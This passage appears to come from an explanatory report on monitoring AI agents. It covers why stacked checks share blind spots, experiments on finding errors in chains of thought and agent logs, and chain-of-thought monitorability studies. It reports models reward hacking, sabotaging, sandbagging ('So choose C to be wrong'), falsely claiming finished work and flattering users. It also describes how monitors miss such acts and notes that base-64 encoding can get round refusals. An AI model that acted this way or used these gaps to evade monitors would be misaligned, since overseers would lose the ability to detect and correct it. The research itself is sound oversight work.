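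| Deliberate deviation | Catches most that the agent writes about, and few others | Catches few if the agent knows what it tests | Catches few from the result alone | Monitors miss openly stated deviations, or reliably catch unstated ones |

### Why more checks may not help

A company might accept that each check is imperfect and rely on having three. Whether this works depends on whether the checks miss the same errors, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

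Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and each of three checks would miss 20% of them on its own. If the checks miss errors independently, 200 errors get past the first, 40 of those get past the second, and 8 of those get past the third, which is 0.8% of the total.

The three checks might instead share a false belief that makes them all miss the same 150 errors. Each check would still miss 200 errors in total, including 50 of the other 850, or about 6%. If these other misses are independent, the chance that all three checks miss a given one of the 850 is about 1 in 5,000, so probably none of the 850 gets through. Together the checks would miss about 15% of all 1,000 errors.

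If the checks were independent, a fourth of the same quality would cut the number of missed errors from 8 to about 2. If all four shared the blind spot, the number would stay at 150. Replacing one of the three checks with a worse one that doesn't share the false belief would help more. If the replacement missed 40% of all errors, including 40% of those in the blind spot, about 61 errors would get through instead of 150.

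*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme illustration. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer safeguards that fail in different conditions from the existing ones, even if the new ones are less reliable. The paper is about methods of making AI systems safe, such as training them on human feedback, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors.

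Ghanem expresses the problem in a formula that he adapts from older work on software reliability. Let *b(x)* be the probability that the agent makes an error in situation *x*, and *t(x)* the probability that the checker misses it. The share of all situations in which an error occurs and escapes is then

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the agent's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate. The second is the covariance of the two rates across situations, which is positive if the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them.

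Testing a monitor on planted errors can therefore underestimate the share of an agent's own errors that it misses. In another invented case, an agent does 1,000 jobs and has out-of-date documentation for 100 of them. It makes 50 errors in those 100 jobs and another 50 in the remaining 900. The monitor reads the same documentation, so it misses 90% of the errors in the first group and 10% in the second. In total, it misses 50 of the agent's 100 errors (45 plus 5). But a researcher who planted errors evenly across all 1,000 jobs would find that the monitor missed only 18% of them.

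Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. Here the ratio is 50 divided by 18, or about 2.8. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. Experiments with planted errors can therefore make a monitor look better than it would be in use.

A monitor and an agent that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes, so the monitor may miss the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have given the same one. Using a monitor from another company may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The overlap may also grow as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*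 (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

A shared document can have the same effect as shared training. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), different agents wrote programs from one specification, and the programs often failed together where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A human reviewer can also adopt an agent's false belief by reading its summary. Ghanem argues that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of the machine. For example, an administrator who would have recognised "orders_2" in a bare list of deleted tables might not question it when the summary describes it as "leftover test table orders_2".

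An extra check can make the work worse if the agent acts on its feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a judge comment on responses that were supposed to follow certain instructions, then had the models revise their responses based on the comments. When the judge could not see any of the instructions, the share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any comments raised it to 87%. The damage was nearly as great in a less extreme case, where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements.

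### Where the comparison with people is weakest

Most of the laboratory findings concern people checking their own work, but monitors and reviewers check work done by others. If AI monitors behave like the human observers who noticed mistakes more readily than slips, the table has slips and premise errors in the wrong order.

There are two reasons to doubt that they will. First, a chain of thought gives a monitor something like the agent's intention, which those observers lacked. Second, the outsiders who were good at finding mistakes could observe the situation for themselves. A newcomer to a nuclear control room can read the instruments and reach a different diagnosis from the operators. A monitor that has only the agent's transcript is more like a newcomer who has only the operators' notes, and so isn't committed to their diagnosis but learns about the plant entirely from people who are.

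Agents also correct some of their own errors before anyone intervenes. *When to Intervene?* describes cases where an agent acknowledges an error and fixes it, and others where the error disappears as the agent continues the task. An agent that mistypes a table's name will often get a message that no such table exists and try again. If agents resemble people in correcting a larger share of their slips than of their mistakes, the errors that remain will include a higher proportion of premise errors. Premise errors could then make up most of the failures that reach users, even if monitors caught both kinds equally well.

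The chain of thought may be a poor record of the agent's intention. It can be incomplete. For example, if the agent plans to "delete the old table" without naming it, the monitor can't tell that the command names the wrong one. The chain of thought can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the action. Suppose the agent deletes the billing records to pass the size check but writes that they appear to be duplicates. The transcript would look the same as if the agent believed this. To detect the deviation, the monitor would need to know whether the records were duplicates, as it would for a premise error.

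When the agent writes down its plan faithfully, deliberate deviations may be easier to catch than honest errors. The captain of the Boeing 777 revealed his deviation to the observer in the cockpit by telling his first officer to ignore the controller. An agent might similarly reveal a deviation in its chain of thought, and a monitor that knows the rule would need no other facts to catch it. An agent that honestly relies on a false premise makes no such admission. This is a serious objection to treating premise errors and deliberate deviations as one class of hard cases.

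But an agent that deviates deliberately and knows what the checks test can look for an action that passes them all, whereas an honest error gets past them by bad luck or because of a shared belief. Fixed miss rates like those in the invented calculation would then be misleading. Finding such an action may take more planning than deleting one table, though, and the planning might appear in what the agent writes. Which effect is stronger depends on how much an agent can plan without writing, and only experiments can settle that.

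Finally, AI systems can go wrong in ways that people do not. Ezell and colleagues, who explicitly do not assume that agents have human-like cognition, mention that some systems refuse a harmful request in plain English but obey it when it is encoded in base-64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. These systems have learned to refuse such requests but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar form. This weakens the case that a monitor will share the agent's blind spots if both use the same model. If the wording of the task caused the agent's error, the same model might detect the error when given the task in different words.

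### Errors that can escape and errors that usually do

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that human reviewers miss errors either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. Further review can help only with fallibility. For example, a reviewer who skims past the word "orders" in a log may notice it on a second reading, but one who doesn't know that "orders_2" went live will approve its deletion however often they read the log.

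The claim that premise errors can evade all three checks is about this second reviewer. It is true in principle, but only for a given set of records and references, since anyone who opened "orders_2" and recognised the customers' names would see the problem. In the hardest case, which Ghanem describes, the specification itself is wrong. Suppose the company's auditors need the old test tables, but whoever wrote the instructions forgot this. The agent, the monitor, the tests and the reviewer may all conform perfectly to the instructions. Only somebody who knows what the company needs can notice the error, and that person may not be among the checkers.

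The argument establishes less about deliberate deviations. They can pass all three checks if the agent leaves its reason out of the text, the tests don't cover what it did, and the reviewer sees only the result. If any of these conditions fails, a checker may catch the deviation. The monitor compares the agent's behavior with a rule that the company can give it, so the company doesn't need to discover any unknown facts.

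The argument can't establish whether checkers miss premise errors and deliberate deviations more often than slips in practice. That depends on how often no checker has the missing fact, how often the error leaves some other trace, and how often checkers overlook errors they could have caught. A higher miss rate also doesn't necessarily mean that more of these errors than slips get through. If an agent makes 100 slips and 4 premise errors, and checkers miss 5% of the slips and all of the premise errors, then 5 slips and 4 premise errors get through.

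The missing reference may also be easy to supply. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the judge achieved 98% of its whole-source recall when given only the most relevant 11% of a source. For the database, a one-line note that "orders_2" went live in the spring would be enough, but somebody who knew this would have to realise that the monitor lacked the information.

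## Experiments on finding honest errors in an AI's reasoning

If the argument from human error also applies to AI, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning should catch slips and miscalculations more often than premise errors. Researchers have tested parts of this by asking language models to find the first error in a chain of thought or an agent's log. The results mostly fit the prediction, but the models also missed errors they had enough information to find.

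### A monitor with a list of nine errors

*Beyond Content Safety* describes a monitor that reads a chain of thought while the model is still writing it. At each paragraph break, the monitor receives the problem and all the reasoning so far, and checks whether the newest paragraph contains an error. If it finds one, it names the kind of error, quotes the faulty words and stops the model. Its instructions list nine kinds of error, from misreading the problem to repeating steps without making progress.

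The researchers tested the monitor on 450 faulty chains, apparently 50 for each kind of error. Some contained natural errors that language models had made on maths problems, and others contained errors caused by attacks meant to derail the model's reasoning. Human annotators marked the first faulty step and the kind of error, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The monitor succeeded only if it picked the same step as the annotators. The table gives its success rate when it used Google's Gemini-3-Flash, with and without the list in its instructions.

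| Kind of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the problem | 92% | 94% |
| Leaves out a condition of the problem | 40% | 42% |
| Translates the problem into the wrong symbols | 78% | 76% |
| Logical fallacy | 96% | 100% |
| Calculation error | 92% | 92% |
| Contradicts an earlier step | 94% | 96% |
| Reasoning loop | 2% | 94% |
| Drifts away from the goal | 30% | 98% |
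| Concludes too early | 44% | 92% |

The list made almost no difference for the first six kinds of error but a very large difference for the last three. A likely reason is that a step in a loop need not contain anything false. In one loop, the model wrote "wait, but hold on" over and over. A monitor told only to look for incorrect reasoning may find nothing incorrect there. The scoring may also have contributed, because a monitor that noticed a loop one paragraph later than the annotators did would get no credit.

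The results for other models suggest that monitors can find errors their instructions don't tell them to look for. Without the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b located 90% of the loops and 86% of the drifts. The list can also make a monitor worse at finding errors. GPT-4o's success rate on contradictions fell from 92% to 72% when it had the list. So a list seems to fill gaps in what a particular model treats as an error, and a developer can't know where those gaps are without testing that model.

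The experiment also can't show how a list affects errors that aren't on it, because every error in the test belonged to one of the nine kinds. *Taxi* groups agents' steps by the similarity of their text and then names the groups, so it doesn't need a fixed list. A fault that recurs often enough can form a group even if nobody anticipated it. But a person or a model must still recognise the group as a fault, and a step that rests on a false belief may look just like the sound steps around it.

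The large improvements in the table matter less for honest errors than they appear to, because loops and drifts came almost entirely from attacks. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the last three kinds made up no more than 1.7% of natural errors. If we weight Gemini's results by how often each kind occurred there, the list raises its overall success rate only from about 85% to 88%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that natural errors of each kind are as easy to find as those in the test.

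Gemini had a low false alarm rate, flagging 2 of 193 sound chains (1.04%) both with and without the list. However, these chains were ordinary solutions to maths problems, and an agent's record contains much more that could look suspicious.

#### The missing condition

The monitor did worst when the model ignored a condition of the problem. No version of it located more than 52% of these errors, even though it was always given the problem. These errors matter more in practice than loops, as they made up 10.8% of the natural errors on Omni-MATH.

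The monitor did much better when the model misinterpreted a condition than when it ignored one. In one problem, a coupon took off twice the value of a customer's rewards, but the model took off half their value. The monitor quoted the sentence with the halving and explained the error. If the model had forgotten the coupon, there would have been no sentence to quote, and the monitor would have had to check each condition to notice that the reasoning never used this one.

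In this respect a missing condition is like a lapse, and the low success rate fits the prediction that monitors catch fewer lapses than slips. But the scoring may explain some of the shortfall. An omission doesn't happen in any particular sentence, so a monitor could notice it and still pick a different step than the annotators did.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's record

A maths problem usually contains every fact needed to solve it, but an agent collects facts as it works, and its record mixes them with failed searches and abandoned ideas. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. To find errors that the agents had made naturally, two language models proposed faulty passages in each run, then two human experts checked the proposals against the record and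 added errors that the models had missed. The experts found errors in 68% of all runs and in 37% of the runs that reached the right answer.

The researchers then selected 1,000 runs with errors, divided each into about 12 passages, and asked language models to pick out the faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the whole record and a simple instruction, found about 30% of the faulty passages in an average run. About 47% of the passages it flagged were faulty, and it located the first error in 15% of the runs.

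Wang and colleagues also built an auditing system called DRIFT, which lists the claims the agent relies on and notes where the agent first treats each one as settled. It then checks whether anything in the record supports each claim and flags the passages that depend on unsupported or contradicted claims. With DRIFT, GPT-5.4 found about 52% of the faulty passages, and about 66% of its flags were correct. It located the first error in only 21% of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of any model on this measure, at 24%.

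One run shows why the first error is hard to locate. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of clues, including when the losing player turned professional. Early on, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking it against all the clues. Later it noted that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016 and counted this as fitting the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won. Most of the simpler auditors flagged this contradiction but not the premature choice that led to it. Two versions of DRIFT flagged both.

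DRIFT found more errors than the simpler auditors because it searched the same record differently, although with GPT-5.4 it processed about three times as much text. The improvement was largest for errors about evidence and conditions, such as accepting a claim that the agent had never verified or misreading what the question required. The simpler auditors caught some of the more explicit errors but were weak on these. A better search of the same record would therefore find some of the errors that monitors miss.

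These figures warrant caution for two reasons. Every run in the test contained an error, so the study gives no false alarm rate for sound runs. Wang and colleagues also kept only errors that an expert could verify from the record. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out any premise error that nothing in the record contradicts. Including those errors would probably lower the detection rate.

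#### Which errors sink a run

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of which error the agent never recovered from. They studied 170 failed runs, in which agents handled customer requests for a shop, investigated faults in cloud services, wrote software and did tasks on the web. These errors were also natural, and human annotators labelled them. Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs, and their agreement averaged 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because all the runs had failed, this study gives no false alarm rate either.

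The AgentRx system writes tests for each step an AI agent takes, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policies and what has happened so far. In one case, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a test that counted the available options in the shop's data and compared the count with the agent's number. After the tests are run, a language model reads the failed ones along with the record of the agent's steps and judges which error was decisive.

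With the failed tests, the model found the right step in 43% of the customer-service runs, up from 30%. The tests helped less with the cloud faults, where the model was already right 80% of the time. Half of the cloud-fault runs had three steps or fewer, so there were few wrong steps to choose from.

The model also had to name the type of error. Barke and colleagues report how often it named the type correctly in the 39 customer-service runs, each of which it judged three times.

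| Decisive error | Runs | Without failed tests | With failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a tool's output | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Agent misunderstands what the user wants | 6 | 6% | 61% |
| Agent departs from its instructions or plan | 8 | 75% | 67% |
| User leaves out necessary information | 13 | 0% | 0% |

The other types occurred in only one or two runs each. The figures measure how often the model named the right cause, so it may have noticed more often than this that something was wrong. The pattern still makes sense, because when an agent misreads a tool's output, the output is in the record and a test can contradict the agent. If the agent instead guesses at information the user never gave, the record contains nothing to check the guess against.

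Malformed tool calls, which are close to slips, were the decisive error in only one of the 170 runs, while misreading a tool's output was decisive in 52. Perhaps agents correct most malformed calls after seeing an error message, but get no such message when they misread a valid output.

Only one run had a malformed call, which is too few to estimate how well monitors catch them. The nearest comparison is the maths experiment, in which Gemini located 92% of calculation errors but only 42% of missing conditions. For agents, auditors are weak at catching unverified evidence, but we don't know how much better they are at catching slips.

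AgentRx could also detect a real problem but attribute it to the wrong step. In one run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned accordingly. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51. People likewise tend to discover their mistakes through odd results, but an odd result late in a run doesn't show which belief was false.

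### A valid argument from a false belief

The errors in these experiments usually conflict with something in the problem or the record, but a premise error may not. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. A monitor that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones tests only for validity.

Suppose the agent that is cleaning up the company's database has a guide to how the company names its tables. It reasons as follows:

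1. My instructions are to delete every test table.
2. The naming guide says that any table whose name ends in a number is a test table.
3. The name "orders_2" ends in a number.
4. So "orders_2" is a test table.
5. So I should delete "orders_2".

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and step 5 from steps 1 and 4. The agent has quoted its instructions and the guide correctly, but the guide is out of date. In the spring the company began storing new orders in "orders_2", so the agent is about to delete live data.

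None of the nine kinds of error fits this chain. The agent has not misread anything, left out a condition, miscalculated, contradicted itself or drifted from its goal. *Beyond Content Safety* defines reasoning as safe if each step is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, the reasoning is no longer than necessary, and nobody has manipulated it. The chain meets this definition, which doesn't require the premises to be true.

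The systems that check agents' records would probably accept the chain too, because they compare the agent's claims with documents, and here the guide is wrong. DRIFT would look for evidence that "orders_2" is a test table and find it in the guide. AgentRx might turn the naming rule into a test, and the deletion would pass it.

The date of the newest row in "orders_2" would expose the error. If a customer placed an order this morning, the table isn't a test table, and the guide's rule is false. A monitor with permission to read the database could check the date with one short query, but only before the agent deletes the table. It would also need a reason to check step 2, which looks like the safest step because it comes straight from a company document.

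Telling a monitor to doubt every factual claim helps little unless the monitor can check those claims. *Beyond Content Safety* also tested an existing method that asks GPT-4o whether each step is factually consistent. It flagged 84% of the sound chains, a false alarm rate that would interrupt most of the agent's correct work. The nine-category monitor flagged 1%, but it used a different model as well as different instructions, so the instructions may not be the whole cause of the difference.

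### Whether models question a premise without being asked

Perhaps a good enough model would doubt the naming guide on its own. Several studies have tested whether models challenge a bad premise, but they tested models that answer questions rather than monitors. Most monitors are the same sort of model with different instructions, so they may behave similarly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, used GPT-4.1 to plant flaws in 1,200 maths problems. They gave the problems to 15 models, once as they stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Another language model judged whether each answer pointed out the flaw. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4% of the problems without the instruction and 74% with it. GPT-4o went from 11% to 57%. Without the instruction, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, pointed out only 41% of the flaws.

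So the models could find most of these flaws but seldom looked for them, or at least seldom mentioned them. This resembles Gemini's results on reasoning loops, and it suggests that monitors should be told to question premises as well as steps. We don't know how many false alarms this would cause, because Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with flawed problems.

The type of flaw also mattered. The models did best when one statement in the problem directly contradicted another, and worst when they had to continue a half-finished solution that contained an error. A monitor that joins partway through an agent's work might similarly accept the earlier work without checking it. The models also missed more flaws in harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out about 48% of the flaws in the easiest problems but only 29% in the hardest.

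Some models noticed a flaw in a problem while reasoning but didn't mention it in their answer. In one problem, Mariah knits with a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein is 364 yards, and she uses 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, so the problem contradicts itself. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this contradiction repeatedly in its chain of thought, decided to ignore the fraction, and gave an answer that didn't mention the contradiction. A monitor that read the chain of thought could have warned the user.

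*RPCBench* (2026) is a similar test that does measure false alarms. It plants false premises in requests for recommendations and pairs each flawed request with a matching sound one. Across 400 pairs, 11 models detected 49% of the false premises without prompting and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests. When they detected a flaw, they could usually say where it was and respond sensibly. Since they rarely objected wrongly, there may be room to make them more suspicious before false alarms become a burden.

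#### Missing premises

A problem can also lack a premise that the answer depends on. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, removed or altered a necessary condition in each of 274 problems, and human reviewers confirmed that the changed problems had no definite answer. A model scored highest if it asked for the missing information and lowest if it made up a value without saying so.

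The researchers used this test to compare ways of training a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B initially scored 22.8 for handling missing premises. Training that rewarded correct answers to solvable problems raised its accuracy on school maths from 84% to 94% but lowered this score to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the reward favoured asking about it, the score rose to 51.7, and accuracy on school maths was 91.5%. That accuracy suggests the model didn't start objecting to many sound problems, although it doesn't directly measure false alarms.

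These scores are averages over graded responses, so they don't measure what share of the gaps the model noticed. But the fall from 22.8 to 8.7 shows a risk in picking a monitor for its skill at solving problems, because ordinary training for that skill can teach a model to fill gaps that a monitor should report.

#### False beliefs about the world

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested factual claims that a model can check only against what it learned in training, unlike a contradiction or a gap, which is visible in the problem itself. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge from collections where each claim was already labelled for truth. They wrote requests that took the claims for granted to different degrees, from neutral questions to demands for an article with supporting evidence.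 A language model evaluated the responses, and its evaluations closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400.

Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, depending on the model. When told to write an article supporting the claim, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. This is worrying for monitors, because an agent also presents its premises as settled facts rather than as questions.

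Reasoning before answering helped a little, though some of the improvement may come from a general readiness to disagree. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned first, it rejected 67% of the false claims instead of 55%, but accepted only 70% of the true ones instead of 77%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so a model can reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which a model had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. Usually it then made small factual errors while collecting evidence, built on them, and reached a confident conclusion. A monitor could treat the early doubt as a sign that a premise needs checking. But the nine-category monitor is instructed not to flag speculation or self-questioning, because good reasoning often contains both. That rule helps avoid false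 alarms, but it might also lead the monitor to ignore the best warning of a premise error.

In 43% of the cases, the model selected or misrepresented evidence in its reasoning to support the claim. These cases are hard to call honest errors, even if the false premise came from the user.

The naming guide would be harder to question than the premises in any of these tests. It has no contradictions or gaps, and no model could have learned from its training data that the company began using "orders_2" in the spring. A careful monitor might still flag that the guide could be out of date, but it would have the same reason to flag every other document the agent relied on.

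## Experiments on finding deliberate deviations in an AI's reasoning

Detecting an agent that deletes the billing records to pass the size check is a different problem from detecting one misled by an outdated naming guide. In the first case, the monitor already has the rule, so it needs only some sign in the text that the agent is about to break it.

There are two reasons to expect such signs. First, Korbak and colleagues argue that some plans are too complicated for a model to work out without writing. Second, developers have tended not to train the chain of thought directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and doesn't punish it for what it writes beforehand. If writing out a plan to cheat helps the model get a high score, training will tend to encourage both the writing and the cheating. The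 second reason holds only while developers continue this practice. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) warn that penalising particular content in the chain can teach a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

In the best-known early study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025), Baker and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI study showed that monitors catch such hacks very reliably when frontier models write code, but other researchers had mixed results with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. So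 a high detection rate for one kind of deviation may not carry over to another.

### Three kinds of test

OpenAI followed this in December 2025 with a much broader set of 13 evaluations. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a monitor that can't read French can't use an honest chain of thought written in French.

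To score a monitor, the researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They get them in three ways.

In an *outcome-property* test, the agent's actions are enough to show whether it deviated. For example, the agent gets a programming task with no honest solution, so if its code passes all the tests, it must have cheated. In one case the model wrote that a trick it was considering was "arguably cheating". In another it cheated and then told the user it had made the fix, without writing anything incriminating in between. In other tests of this kind, researchers give the agent a secret instruction to sabotage a codebase, or they break its tools to see whether it falsely claims to have finished the job.

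In an *intervention* test, researchers change the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor must then work out from the model's chain of thought whether the new prompt caused the change. In one test, researchers warned the model that it would not be deployed if it was found to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. A model given this warning wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Other interventions are milder, such as telling the model that the user wrote the story it has to judge.

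A *process* test uses a problem that can be solved in only a few ways. One such problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory before it decays. Experts listed three methods for solving it, all using ideas from relativity. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of one in the text.

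The process tests involve no misbehaviour, and most intervention tests concern influences that break no rule when they affect an answer. Guan and colleagues include both kinds of test partly because better-behaved models may soon provide too few examples of misbehaviour to measure. They found some correlation between results on neutral and misbehaviour tests, but the outcome-property tests provide the most direct evidence about deliberate deviations.

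### How the score works

The researchers call their score g-mean². For an outcome-property test, it is

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate).

The monitor from the earlier database example, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that flagged half of cases at random would score 0.25.

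Unlike many common measures, g-mean² doesn't change with how often the agent misbehaves. F1 does, because it combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine. The database monitor's F1 would be 0.43 if 50 of the 1,000 jobs were bad but only 0.07 if 5 were, although the monitor would be equally good at telling bad jobs from good ones. F1 could therefore make a model look hard to monitor just because it rarely misbehaved. The disadvantage of g-mean² is that it doesn't reflect the share of alarms that are genuine, which a company still needs to know if it has to investigate every alarm.

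Intervention tests need a more complicated score because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks option D on a four-option question 25% of the time, but 85% of the time when the prompt hints at D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Guan and colleagues give full marks for detection to any monitor that attributes at least 71% of them to the hint. A monitor that did so for only half would get 0.50 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.71. They then multiply this by a term for false alarms:

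g-mean² = detection score × √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the share of answers other than D that the monitor correctly does not flag when the hint is present, and *b* is the share of all answers it does not flag when there is no hint. If both are 90%, the monitor's score is about 0.64.

This scoring is lenient. The 85% figure would arise if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed otherwise. In that case, the hint would have determined 94% of the D answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of these hint-determined answers and still receive the maximum detection score.

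Process tests have no false alarm rate, so the score is the detection rate. A model that gets the muon's speed wrong may have used the right method and made an arithmetic error, so a monitor that reports a valid method isn't necessarily wrong.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and let it read the agent's chain of thought alone, the agent's actions alone (its commands, their results and its final answer), or both. Averaged over the tests, the monitor did much better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions alone, and generally did best with both.

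The actions were less useful than the reasoning, partly because a log alone often doesn't show whether a deviation was deliberate. The design of the tests also favours the reasoning, since intervention and process tests are about why or how a model reached an answer, which its actions seldom show. For a deviation that is obvious from the log, such as deleting a forbidden table, access to the reasoning should help less than it did on average.

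Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, so developers can choose between them. Choosing the small model takes more computing and gives slightly worse performance, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". They also asked the agent follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor's score improved more when it saw the chain of thought the agent wrote in response than when it saw only the agent's answer, and OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in what they tell the user.

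#### Which deviations the monitors caught

Detection rates were high in most of the outcome-property tests, including those for cheating on impossible programming tasks and for sabotage. When Guan and colleagues examined the apparent misses in these tests, they found misses that seemed to come from wrong labels. The exception was the test with broken tools, which had real misses: agents falsely claimed to have finished, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. The researchers point out that such a lie is simple, so the model probably doesn't need to reason about it first.

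Monitors also did very badly on Scruples, a set of stories in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The test checks whether a model changes its verdict to please the user, and whether its reasoning shows this. A model may soften its judgement without deciding to, so many of these cases may not be deliberate deviations. Still, neither flattery nor a one-line lie takes much reasoning. Deleting the billing records takes one command, so it may be more like the lie than a long act of sabotage.

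The monitors' false alarm rates were worse than their detection rates. Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, because the monitor had flagged an agent that attempted sabotage and failed, and the labels counted only successful sabotage. The researchers removed some of these cases. They expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use but did not measure this.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, found that false alarms were a larger problem than misses. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and had a small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, monitor the reasoning of six open models. For Qwen3-14B, their measure of false alarms on answers that the cue had not changed was 54.7%. They calculated this by multiplying the share of all answers that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer.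 The product equals the true share of these false alarms only if the monitor flagged changed and unchanged answers equally often. If it flagged changed answers more often, the true share would be lower.

Yang and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure. A model wrote openly that it had relied on a misleading cue, and the monitor accepted this as a reasonable use of the information. An agent can therefore state a deviation openly and still get past a monitor that doesn't recognise it as one. The company could reduce this risk for the billing records by stating the prohibition plainly to the monitor.

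### Doubtful labels and induced behaviour

All these scores depend on labels for misbehaviour, which are hard to get right. For example, an "impossible" programming task may require an absurdly short program. If a model manages to write one, the test labels an honest solution as cheating, and a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong is scored as having missed cheating. If the model instead treats the limit as a typo and openly changes it, reasonable people might disagree about whether it cheated.

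Another weakness of intervention tests, Bürger and colleagues argue, is that they usually can't establish that an influence was absent. For example, a hint at option D may have affected a model's reasoning even if the model finally chose B. A monitor that reported the hint's influence would then be right, but the test would count its report as a false alarm. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave false alarms out of their score.

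There is also no common test for comparing companies, and measuring monitorability is still an open research problem. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitorability, and found that the companies use different tasks, measures and conditions. A score of 0.7 from one company therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.7 from another. Much of the testing is private, so outsiders have difficulty repeating it. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and acknowledge that this may have raised the scores of OpenAI's agents, since monitor and agent may phrase things similarly.

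A more basic limitation is that researchers induced most of the misbehaviour, either by telling agents to commit sabotage or by giving them tasks they could complete only by cheating. This lets researchers label the misbehaviour, but may make it too easy to detect. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that a model often mentions the part of the prompt that induced it to misbehave, so a monitor can succeed just by looking for that mention. This cue is absent when an agent decides by itself to misbehave, for example by deleting billing records.

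These tests also can't show how many deliberate deviations escape notice in ordinary use. They include only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of and knew how to label, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this second limitation for its own evaluations. A 90% detection rate on planted sabotage would be good evidence that a monitor can recognise sabotage when an agent writes about it, but the rate in ordinary use could be different.

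### Does necessary reasoning have to be visible?

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that earlier failures of monitoring came from tasks that were too easy. In their view, the model could work out its answer without writing anything, so its chain of thought was only a justification after the fact. They argue that the reasoning becomes monitorable when a task is so hard that the model can't do it without the chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues' experiments on such tasks found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

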